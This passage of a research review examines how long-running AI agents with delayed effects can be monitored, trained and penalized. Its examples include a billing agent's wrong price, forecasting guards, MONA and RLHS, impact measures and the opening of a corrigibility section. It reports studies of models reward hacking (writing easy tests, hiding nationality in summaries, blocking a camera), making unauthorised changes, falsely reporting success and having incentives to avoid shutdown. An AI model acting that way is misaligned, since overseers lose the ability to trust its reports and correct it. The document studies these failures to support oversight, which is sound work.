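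| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 68.0% | 0.072 |
| Given the true future | 68.0% | 0.052 |
| Trained to forecast, but judging without a forecast | 55.7% | 0.123 |
| Never trained to forecast | 52.6% | 0.149 |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 63.9% | 0.254 |

Forecasting seems to help, since versions of the guard without it let more attacks through and blocked more harmless work. But when the researchers trained the two tasks separately, the guard did worse than one that had never learned to forecast.

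The version that received the true future sets an upper limit on performance that no real guard could reach, yet it still failed in 5.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for VANGUARD. Better forecasts alone would therefore remove little more than a quarter of VANGUARD's failures, and the rest would need better judgement. The differences are small, and the researchers trained and tested each version only once.

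For an overseer, the most relevant test is the one that limited how much of the run the guard could see.

| Share of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.166 | 0.288 | 0.842 |
| 25% | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.498 |
| 50% | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.279 |
| 75% | 0.062 | 0.150 | 0.151 |
| 100% | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.075 |

Given only the first quarter of a run, VANGUARD prevented 15% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, 31% on AgentLAB and 41% of the unsafe runs on LPS-Bench. Qwen3Guard, an older guard, did better on LPS-Bench at that stage (0.332), but got worse when given more of the run. In the billing run, the agent has already changed more than 300 accounts by about 23:04, a quarter of the way through. Forecasts this early can justify a closer look, but they miss too much to replace other checks.

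It is uncertain how well these results carry over to real work. The training runs used simulated tools, and GPT-5.5's labels alone determined what counted as safe. The benchmarks consist largely of attacks, but nobody attacked the billing company. VANGUARD also reads at most 6,000 characters of the run, which would cover 60 of the billing agent's 10,001 calls if each call and its result took up 100 characters.

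A forecast could still help catch the wrong price. An accurate one made just after 22:30 would include 2,000 charges of $49, and the guard could compare that price with the $39 in the instruction. None of these benchmarks was designed to test whether a guard would catch a simple typing error. Some impact penalties also use forecasts, as the next section explains.

### Why long runs defeat step-by-step guards

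Any guard that judges every step has a problem with long runs. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps, independently each time. The chance that a harmless run of 500 steps passes without a false alarm is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

or less than 1%. The average run of that length would have five false alarms. The billing run, at 10,001 calls, would have about 100, or one every two and a half minutes.

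Real alarms would be hard to find among the false ones. If the guard wrongly flagged 1% of steps, one run in 100 contained a harmful step, and the guard caught that step 90% of the time, then 100 runs of 500 steps each would produce about 500 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. Because nearly every alarm would be false, an overseer would start ignoring the guard.

For 90% of harmless 500-step runs to pass without a false alarm, the guard's false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.02% per step. For the billing run, the limit would be about one in 95,000 steps. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but the guard then misses more harmful steps.

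The formula overstates the problem when errors cluster. A guard that misclassifies one kind of call may flag all 2,000 card charges and nothing else, and a person can dismiss those alarms together. In the extreme case, where the guard is wrong about either every step of a run or none, 99% of harmless runs would still pass. The errors of real guards fall somewhere between this extreme and the independence that the formula assumes.

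Checking fewer steps also reduces false alarms. If the guard checked only irreversible calls, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as Anthropic estimates, it would check four steps in a run of 500. About 96% of harmless runs would pass without a false alarm. But the guard would not check the call that wrote the price table, because that call was reversible at the time.

A monitor can keep a running judgement of the whole run instead of judging each step separately. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the agent drifted away from its task. They tested nine ways of scoring single steps, such as by how uncertain a language model was about each one, with three different models. The best combination of scoring method and model had a 73% chance of ranking a drifting example above a harmless one, compared with 50% for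 guessing.

They then had a model score each complete run on whether the agent had stayed within its role, was still pursuing the user's goal, and had evidence for what it did. These scores separated drifting runs from harmless ones 97–99% of the time. He and colleagues built a live monitor on the same idea. Before the run, it lists what the agent has to accomplish and what would count as proof of each item. During the run, a language model describes each step in a fixed format, and ordinary software adds up the deviations over time.

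The question about evidence works for the billing run because nothing in the instruction supports $49. But the monitor had more trouble when an agent seemed to make progress but achieved nothing, or kept working after the task was done. Catching this depended on whether an outside observer could tell that the task was complete.

### Inspecting what the agent changed

All the methods so far rely on a record of the run, which includes the agent's own description of what it did. A judge can also inspect the files, accounts and queues directly. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares three judges that use the same model and the same definitions of harm. One could read only the transcript, one could only inspect the environment with read-only tools, and one could do both.

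Their tests covered work on a computer desktop, in a file system and in a web browser. For 127 harmful runs, both of the first two judges gave a verdict:

| Which judge found the harm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| Only the one that inspected the environment | 33 |
| Only the one that read the transcript | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

A judge that saw only the transcript caught 60% of the harms, and a judge that saw only the environment caught 78%. Raising an alarm when either judge flagged a run caught 86%. In some of the runs that only the environment judge caught, the agent had put stolen data in an unusual place, and the transcript looked innocent. The transcript showed the agent's intentions better. In most of the ten cases that only the transcript judge caught, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction without leaving a visible change.

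Giving one judge both sources worked less well than expected. On the desktop tests, it caught 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges caught 77%. It also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run against 24.1 for the judge without a transcript. Apparently, a judge checks less when it has already read an account of what happened.

The account can also mislead a judge. Setia and colleagues varied the wording of an agent's task while keeping its harmful action the same. The transcript judge caught four of six harmful runs when the task asked only for confirmation that the agent had complied, but just one of six when the task also described the work as authorised. The environment judge caught all six under both wordings. Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but it is plausible that describing the work as authorised makes harm harder to catch from the transcript,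 because the transcript judge often justified its mistakes by noting that the agent had followed instructions.

The environment judge missed one harm because a program for recording keystrokes had not yet taken effect when the judge looked. It missed another because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Similarly, a judge looking only at the billing company's current accounts could not tell which customers had lost a discount and which had never had one. The judge therefore needs a copy of the earlier state and a list of queued e-mails and pending payments, as well as the current accounts.

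Inspection raised more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the environment judge raised 14, compared with six for the transcript judge. Setia and colleagues don't recommend inspection as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its results vary. They intend it for use after a run, mainly to discover harms that a benchmark's fixed checks miss.

When effects arrive late, a check after the run can still be early enough. The environment judge averaged 1.5 to 2.5 minutes per desktop run. If a similar judge started at 02:15 and took ten times as long because there was more to inspect, it would finish by 02:40, leaving more than three hours to clear the mail queue. It would need to know the approved price, however.

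### Training on advice that only looks good

Developers face the same timing problem when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, someone has to score the model's behaviour, usually before its effects appear. If the score depends on how good the work looks at that moment, the model learns to make its work look good.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with chatbots that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, but none of the three products on offer had it. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. A customer who believes the claim is satisfied until the product arrives.

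They explain the fault by comparing two ways of estimating how useful the advice is. Let *U* be the benefit the customer finally gets, which depends on the true state of the world, *s*:

*V*(foresight) = the average of *U*(*s*) over what the customer believes after the conversation,

*V*(hindsight) = the average of *U*(*s*) over what a separate simulator predicts.

The chatbot can raise the first value by making the customer too optimistic, but this can't raise the second, because the simulator makes its prediction without reading the conversation.

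Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating of a chatbot's advice. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, who then decides what to buy. The customer rates the advice only after the simulator reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the simulator, and each advice task had 10,000 training comparisons.

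Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
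| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that lacked the required feature counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. People who used the first chatbot averaged below 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing. A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would still have slightly preferred that chatbot.

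The study used small models and a very simple kind of consequence. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact in a table, so the simulator was unlikely to get it wrong. Predicting how 2,000 customers will react to a new price is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need better simulations.

### Approval by an overseer who looks ahead

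Farquhar and colleagues worry about a different danger, that an agent may use an early step to make a later score meaningless. Rewards based on outcomes can make this worse. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. A billing agent could similarly learn to write a weak check of its saved copy, so that the copy always passes.

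Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. It happens because ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow. At step *t*, the agent learns to maximise

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later ones. Their alternative, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), maximises only

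*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

*A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. The agent no longer benefits from writing easy tests, because the first step gets no credit when the program later passes them.

In the programming experiment, the MONA model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, according to tests that the model never saw. In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example,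 the model described a Welsh teacher's job as stable but recommended further checks for an English teacher with identical finances. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as is possible without it.

The third experiment was a grid game in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the published figures for a neural-network version. The agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it cheated in none and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

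Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user. They also said an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn anything like AlphaGo's famous move, because an overseer would not have approved it. For these reasons, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future agents whose plans people can't follow.

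The method also needs an overseer who can judge each step. It tolerated some error in the grid game, and letting the agent plan a few steps ahead helped when the approval was unreliable, but planning too far ahead brought the cheating back. Heath replaced the perfect approval with one learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned the game. Because it completed the task so rarely, its lack of cheating is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating.

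### Hindsight or foresight?

RLHS recommends that evaluators see an action's consequences, at least in simulation, before they give feedback. MONA recommends nearly the opposite, that approval depend on what an overseer expects. The MONA paper also tested judging by outcomes instead. In the loan experiment, it scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model then made the right decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this led the fixed copy to the answer that scored best.

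The two results are compatible because the outcome measures differed. A shopper who needs 8K resolution is better off with a product that has it, and the chatbot can't change the product. In the loan experiment, the outcome score rewarded something the designers had forbidden. Hindsight corrects false expectations, but it doesn't help when the score measures the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS that foresight, combined with other methods against one-step cheating, will be safer for agents more capable than people.

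A developer could reasonably use both methods for a billing agent. Simulating consequences would suit questions with a factual answer that the agent can't influence, such as whether a customer will pay the approved price. Approving single steps would suit work that affects later checks, such as making the backup. An approver who compared the price table with the instruction would also catch the $49 mistake. MONA's restriction on credit would not have prevented that mistake, because the agent made it in a single step.

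Later work applies hindsight to agents that use tools. *RELACE* (2026) estimates how much each action contributed to a finished run. The model calculates the action's likelihood twice, first from the text available when it acted and then with the final observation added. The difference between the two results gives the action's score, so scoring requires no new runs. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses a teacher that reassesses each action in light of the feedback that action produced, and trains the agent towards the teacher's judgement.

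These methods can only use consequences that have appeared by the time of scoring. For the billing agent's price table, the feedback is that the database accepted it, and the final observation at 02:15 is a report of success. To learn from the e-mails and the payments, the developer would have to wait until Thursday or simulate what happens after the run ends.

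## Can an agent be rewarded for preventing and repairing delayed effects?

The methods in the previous section depend on somebody judging which consequences are good or bad, and nobody can list them all beforehand. The billing company might forbid the agent from deleting accounts but not think to forbid it from leaving a copy of every customer's terms in a public folder. An impact measure doesn't need such a list, because it penalises the agent for any change to the world beyond what its task requires.

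Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state).

The baseline is an imagined course of events, *d* measures how far the actual state differs from it, and the weight β sets how much that difference reduces the reward. Suppose a robot could save a few seconds by walking into a vase. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved, so the robot walks around it. A robot making an omelette also breaks eggs irreversibly, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

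An impact measure would not have caught the $49 price, because $39 is also a change from the old price. It is relevant to what the agent does besides its task and to whether the agent cleans up effects that are already on their way.

### How much has changed?

One simple measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

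*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *y*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *y*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *y* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Three vases, each broken or intact, have eight possible combinations. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all eight at the start. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of the eight, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven, so the penalty is 7/8, or about 0.88.

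Attainable utility, a related measure by Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of other goals, and the penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue them. The standard version counts gains as well as losses, so it penalizes an agent for acquiring new powers, but also for improving something.

### What would have happened otherwise?

If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing the world. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. A billing agent with this baseline would have a reason to reverse a customer's change of address.

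Designers therefore compare the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. That can mean several things.

| Baseline | Imagined course of events | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | The agent never acted | Can reward undoing the task's results |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent did everything except its last action | Misses delayed effects and gives no credit for repairs |
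| Inaction from now on | The agent takes no further action | Assumes that stopping is harmless |

The third baseline resembles the second but concerns the future. Before each action, the agent compares what would happen if it took that action with what would happen if it stopped immediately.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, explain the weakness of the stepwise baseline with the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still intact. When the vase hits the ground a few seconds later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that last step. The broken vase is therefore part of the baseline, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

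Queued e-mails can escape the penalty in the same way. At 01:00 the billing agent adds 2,000 messages to a queue. It could still clear the queue, so it has put almost nothing out of reach. At 06:00 the mail server sends the messages, regardless of what the agent does in that minute.

### Simulating inaction

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. (This is unrelated to rollback.) The designer runs one simulation from the state after the action and another from the state that would exist without it. The vase breaks in the first but not in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase.

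The simulation has to run for long enough. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper adds up the differences at every future step but gives later steps less weight. If a permanent effect begins *k* steps after the action, it counts for

γ*ᵏ*

of its full size, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose each step is a minute and γ is 0.99. The e-mails go out 300 minutes after the agent queues them, so their effect counts for only 5% of its full size. The payments settle after 2,880 minutes and count for practically nothing. With γ at 0.9999, the figures are 97% and 75%. A discount that suits a short game can therefore remove most of the penalty for the delayed effects that an overseer cares about.

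Like the forecasting guards in the previous section, rollouts need a model that predicts what the world will do. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also point out that the simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. A billing agent that cancels a wrong charge to submit the right one would likewise be penalized for a future in which the customer never gets a bill. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would really do next.

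### The door and the vase

Even a perfect rollout gives the agent no reason to repair what it has started. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper shows this with an agent that has to go from a house to a shop. It must open the door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

The paper gives no figures, so suppose that reaching the shop earns 20 points, breaking the vase subtracts 10, and the extra step of closing the door subtracts 1. Suppose also that the penalty counts only losses, and that the broken vase is the only loss that matters.

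With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation where the agent then does nothing. It loses them even if it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so leaving for the shop adds no further penalty. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the vase is intact in the imagined world, and the agent loses points only if the vase really breaks.

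| What the agent does | Total with the stepwise baseline | Total with inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Closes the door | 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

The stepwise agent leaves the door open to save one point, while the other agent closes it. The stepwise result is worse under a measure that counts gains as well as losses, because closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. That measure treats saving the vase as a change, so the agent would lose another 10 points for closing the door and finish with −1.

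Suppose the billing agent rereads its instruction at 01:30 and notices the wrong price. The stepwise baseline already penalized it for the e-mails at 01:00, so it gains nothing by clearing the queue. Under the start-of-task baseline, clearing the queue removes the penalty, which is the incentive an overseer wants when somebody can still cancel the delayed effects.

### When undoing is the wrong thing to do

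The start-of-task baseline also rewards some unwanted repairs. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

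This is called offsetting. A billing agent could do the same by moving 2,000 customers to the new plan, collecting its reward and then restoring the old plan. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. But this also means the agent has no reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is a means to the task's goal or the goal itself. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. The intact vase on the belt is the purpose of the task, so the agent should leave it alone. The billing agent should withdraw any extra access it gave itself for the job but not cancel correct charges.

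This distinction is harder to write into a reward. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest keeping the start-of-task baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, not only at the moment of completion. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful effects of the completed state. Many tasks also have no single finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown (see the next section).

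Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a graph of causes and effects. The agent would leave the effects of reaching the goal in place and could undo the rest. In the billing run, the confirmation e-mails and the charges follow from the new plan, while a temporary login does not. Somebody has to draw the graph, and the researchers say that extending the idea to tasks without a clear goal is an open problem.

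### A limited window

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing since the start of the plan. This gives the agent a reason to undo temporary effects that arise during the plan, such as an open door, but not changes made before the plan began.

This limit matters because reversing an old change can harm people who now rely on it. But the compromise only partly solves the two problems, since the agent may still undo good results within the window and ignore effects that arrive after it.

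The length of the window is therefore hard to choose. For the billing run, a window from 22:00 to 02:15 would close before the e-mails went out. A window that lasted until the payments settled on Thursday would cover the e-mails, but it would also give the agent two days to gain by reversing changes that customers had already seen. Giving each effect its own window, which closes at that effect's commitment point, might work better, but the agent would then need to know when that point is.

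### When doing nothing is dangerous

All three inaction baselines treat doing nothing as a neutral reference. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot that hasn't started work, but not for an agent in charge of something that is already moving. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, an agent is driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats makes no difference, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

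Comparing the outcome with inaction from the start doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing from the start would also end in a crash.

A long-running agent creates this problem as it works. At 22:00, the billing agent could do nothing and leave every customer as before. By 23:00, doing nothing leaves customers split between two plans, and by 01:30, doing nothing lets the queued e-mails go out. A better baseline would be to continue to the next safe stopping point and halt there. But somebody who knows the task has to design that baseline, and Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

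Chance makes it harder to specify what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't prevent this when it would happen, and it shouldn't break the vase itself the other nine times. Its effects should be compared with what the person would have done on that particular day, which only a simulation can replay. If ten of the billing company's customers would have left on Tuesday anyway and 14 do, nobody can tell which four left because of the agent.

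In some settings, nearly every action changes many details. Lindner and colleagues observe that a strong penalty for changes then stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one allows real harm. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two exact histories. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned this idea into a working method.

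### Which changes count?

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the weight of waste it releases. It chooses the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative would have released harmless oxygen. Changing β doesn't help, because the penalty measures weight instead of harm. A designer can make some goals or states count more than others, but this brings back part of the list that impact measures were meant to avoid.

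Choosing β is difficult in any case. A cautious designer starts with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowers it until the agent does its job. But the range of values that make the agent both useful and safe can be narrow, and a designer who lowers β in fixed steps may skip it. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

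They also describe a loophole for agents with sub-agents. Attainable utility penalizes an agent for increasing its own abilities. If the agent creates a sub-agent that it doesn't control, and the sub-agent gains the abilities instead, the measure may not count them. Measures that penalize only lost abilities don't have this loophole. The agent also calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it benefits if that model underestimates the harm.

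### Results in small simulated worlds

Researchers tested these ideas in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 games each. The table shows the results for the discounted version of relative reachability.

| Test | Starting state as baseline | Inaction since the start | Stepwise, with rollouts |
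|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the customer's sushi alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Take the vase off the belt and leave it off | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Push a box aside without trapping it in a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The simpler measure, which checks whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction was irreversible, so the measure gave the agent no reason to prefer the less damaging direction.

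The stepwise baseline thus looked best in 2018, but none of the tests included a harm that the agent could start and then prevent, as in the door example. In 2020, four of the same five researchers recommended the start-of-task baseline instead. Their new method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out future tasks, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing. If reaching a future goal takes *n* steps from the actual state and *n*′ steps from the baseline state, the goal is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers, so the agent gains nothing by making the goal easier to reach than it would have been anyway. In a world without chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

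They tested it on five gridworlds. Without any penalty, agents caused one side effect per game in the two simplest side-effect tests and two or three in the others. An exact version of the method caused none and left the sushi alone, but it ran out of memory on the largest board, which had three boxes and three coins. A version with a small neural network ran on that board but caused 1.04 side effects per game. The door was not among the five tests, so these results don't show how well the method prevents delayed effects.

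In 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds. These measures require observations of the state of the world, but an agent with access to e-mail and the web can observe only a small part of it.

### Side effects of today's agents

Researchers working with language-model agents have mostly measured side effects rather than penalized them in training. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on tasks in nine simulated apps, including e-mail and payments. They then added four hazards to the same tasks: a request to change the task from someone without authority, a record containing planted instructions, a text mentioning a change in an app that the task doesn't involve, and a call that fails without showing whether it took effect.

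The "hidden cost" in the title refers to the drop in the agents' own success, from 69.5% of runs to 31.3% with all four hazards present. Lia and Dipta also recorded the agents' other actions.

| Share of runs | No hazard | Only the text about another app | All four hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effect outside the task | 1.5% | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Attempted change in an app outside the task | 0.5% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
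| False or exaggerated report of success | 27.4% | 28.8% | 61.4% |

The agents rarely took irreversible actions outside their task on their own. Most of the increase in such actions came from following a suggestion in something they had read. That is encouraging for a closed test system, but less so for an agent that reads a company's mail overnight. The false reports are a separate problem for overseers, because when an agent reports success, nobody has a reason to look for effects that need repair.

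The failed call is the hazard closest to a delayed effect, since the agent doesn't yet know what its action has done. When this was the only hazard, agents mishandled it in about half of runs, usually by repeating the call without checking. The effect happened twice in 41% of the mishandled runs, so roughly one run in five overall ended with a duplicate, such as a second payment. The app refused the repeat in another 51% of the mishandled runs, which supports building protection into the tools.

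*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found more side effects in tasks that had no such hazards but were designed to tempt agents into overstepping. Eleven models carried out 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one change that the user had not authorised. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same problem.

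The paper's main finding is that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This overstates how often agents complete a task and also make an unauthorised change, because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should have asked a question first. The scoring program counts these tasks as successful whatever the agent does. In the other tasks, the share was 4.1%. The rate of unauthorised changes across all runs also varied widely between models, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

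Neither study counts harm caused by reading. The first section's timetable treats reading as changing nothing, as do most tests, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on cases where reading something removes an option they need later. An everyday example is a single-use link, which an agent uses up by opening it to see what it contains.

### Credit for repair

*Task Success Is Not Enough* defines side effects in a way that avoids the baseline problem:

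side effects = changes the agent made − changes it was allowed to make.

The agent is scored against a list of permitted changes instead of an imagined world in which it does nothing. The task's intended results are on the list, so the agent can't improve its score by undoing them. However, somebody has to write the list for every task, and people can disagree about what belongs on it. Three reviewers who had not worked on the paper checked a sample of doubtful changes. Most of them reached a clear verdict on 78 changes, and that verdict matched the list for 72.

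However, this score would have the same weakness as the stepwise baseline if it were used as a reward. If an agent comments on the wrong ticket and then deletes the comment, the comment still counts against it, and the deletion may count as a second violation. Lia and Dipta likewise count an agent as having followed planted instructions even if it later reversed the action. Counting reversed actions makes sense for measuring how often agents overstep. But both studies stop scoring when the run ends, and to train an agent to repair its mistakes, a developer would need another score, taken when the effects become final. For the billing e-mails, that means checking at 06:00 whether the wrong messages went out.

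Asking for confirmation prevents some side effects. In a smaller test in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an instruction to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also reduced task success by 13–17 percentage points.

Kovalenko and Redchych, who trained small models to ask before destructive calls, also tested whether penalties help. They marked the action that made an example go wrong, such as a deletion without permission or an unnecessary call, and trained the models to avoid it. This did not improve on training with good examples alone, which raised one model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop not seen in training. The models learned from recorded examples rather than by acting and being penalized for the consequences, so the result doesn't show that an impact penalty would fail. It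 does suggest showing agents how to clear a queue or restore an account, as well as penalizing them for causing the problem.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to language models and adjust the weight automatically. Their method doesn't retrain the agent. At each step, the main model scores the available actions by how useful they are, and several smaller models, the overseers, score them for matters such as honesty and harm. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

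usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ plays the part of β. After each step, λ changes by

η × (violation − target rate),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel the effect of one violation.

They tested this on text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each with a different ethical concern. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

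| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. There were only ten runs, so the smaller differences in reward could be due to chance. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the rates depend on that model's judgement.

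The choice of baseline is useful for live processes. These games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations at each point as the baseline. In the door example, that could be closing the door, which would then carry no penalty. But the agent would have no positive reason to close it unless λ was high enough to rule out leaving it open.

They also prove a limit on the violation rate when feedback arrives late. After *n* decisions, the average rate is at most

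target + (*C* + *D*)/*n*,

where *D* is the longest delay, measured in decisions, and *C* depends on the starting weight, the speed of adjustment and the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe. As *n* grows, the delay matters less and less, so a late verdict doesn't spoil the guarantee in the long run. Overman and Bayati say that the method suits long-run rates better than very rare disasters.

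The limit may be uninformative within a single run. The billing agent charges 2,000 cards before it learns whether any of the payments was wrong, so *D* and *n* are both about 2,000 and the limit is above 100%. If the agent did the same job every night for 100 nights, it would make 200,000 charges and learn the result of each about 4,000 charges later. The delay would then add only two percentage points to the limit, but the agent would still not learn the results of the first night's charges until Thursday.

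## Will an agent accept being stopped and leave things in order?

An impact penalty can discourage an agent from changing more than its task requires, but it doesn't determine what the agent does when someone orders it to stop. The agent has to halt, and it should do so without leaving customers on two different plans or a queue of incorrect e-mails. Most of the theory is about getting the agent to halt, and much of it assumes that halting does no harm.

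### Why an agent might avoid a stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
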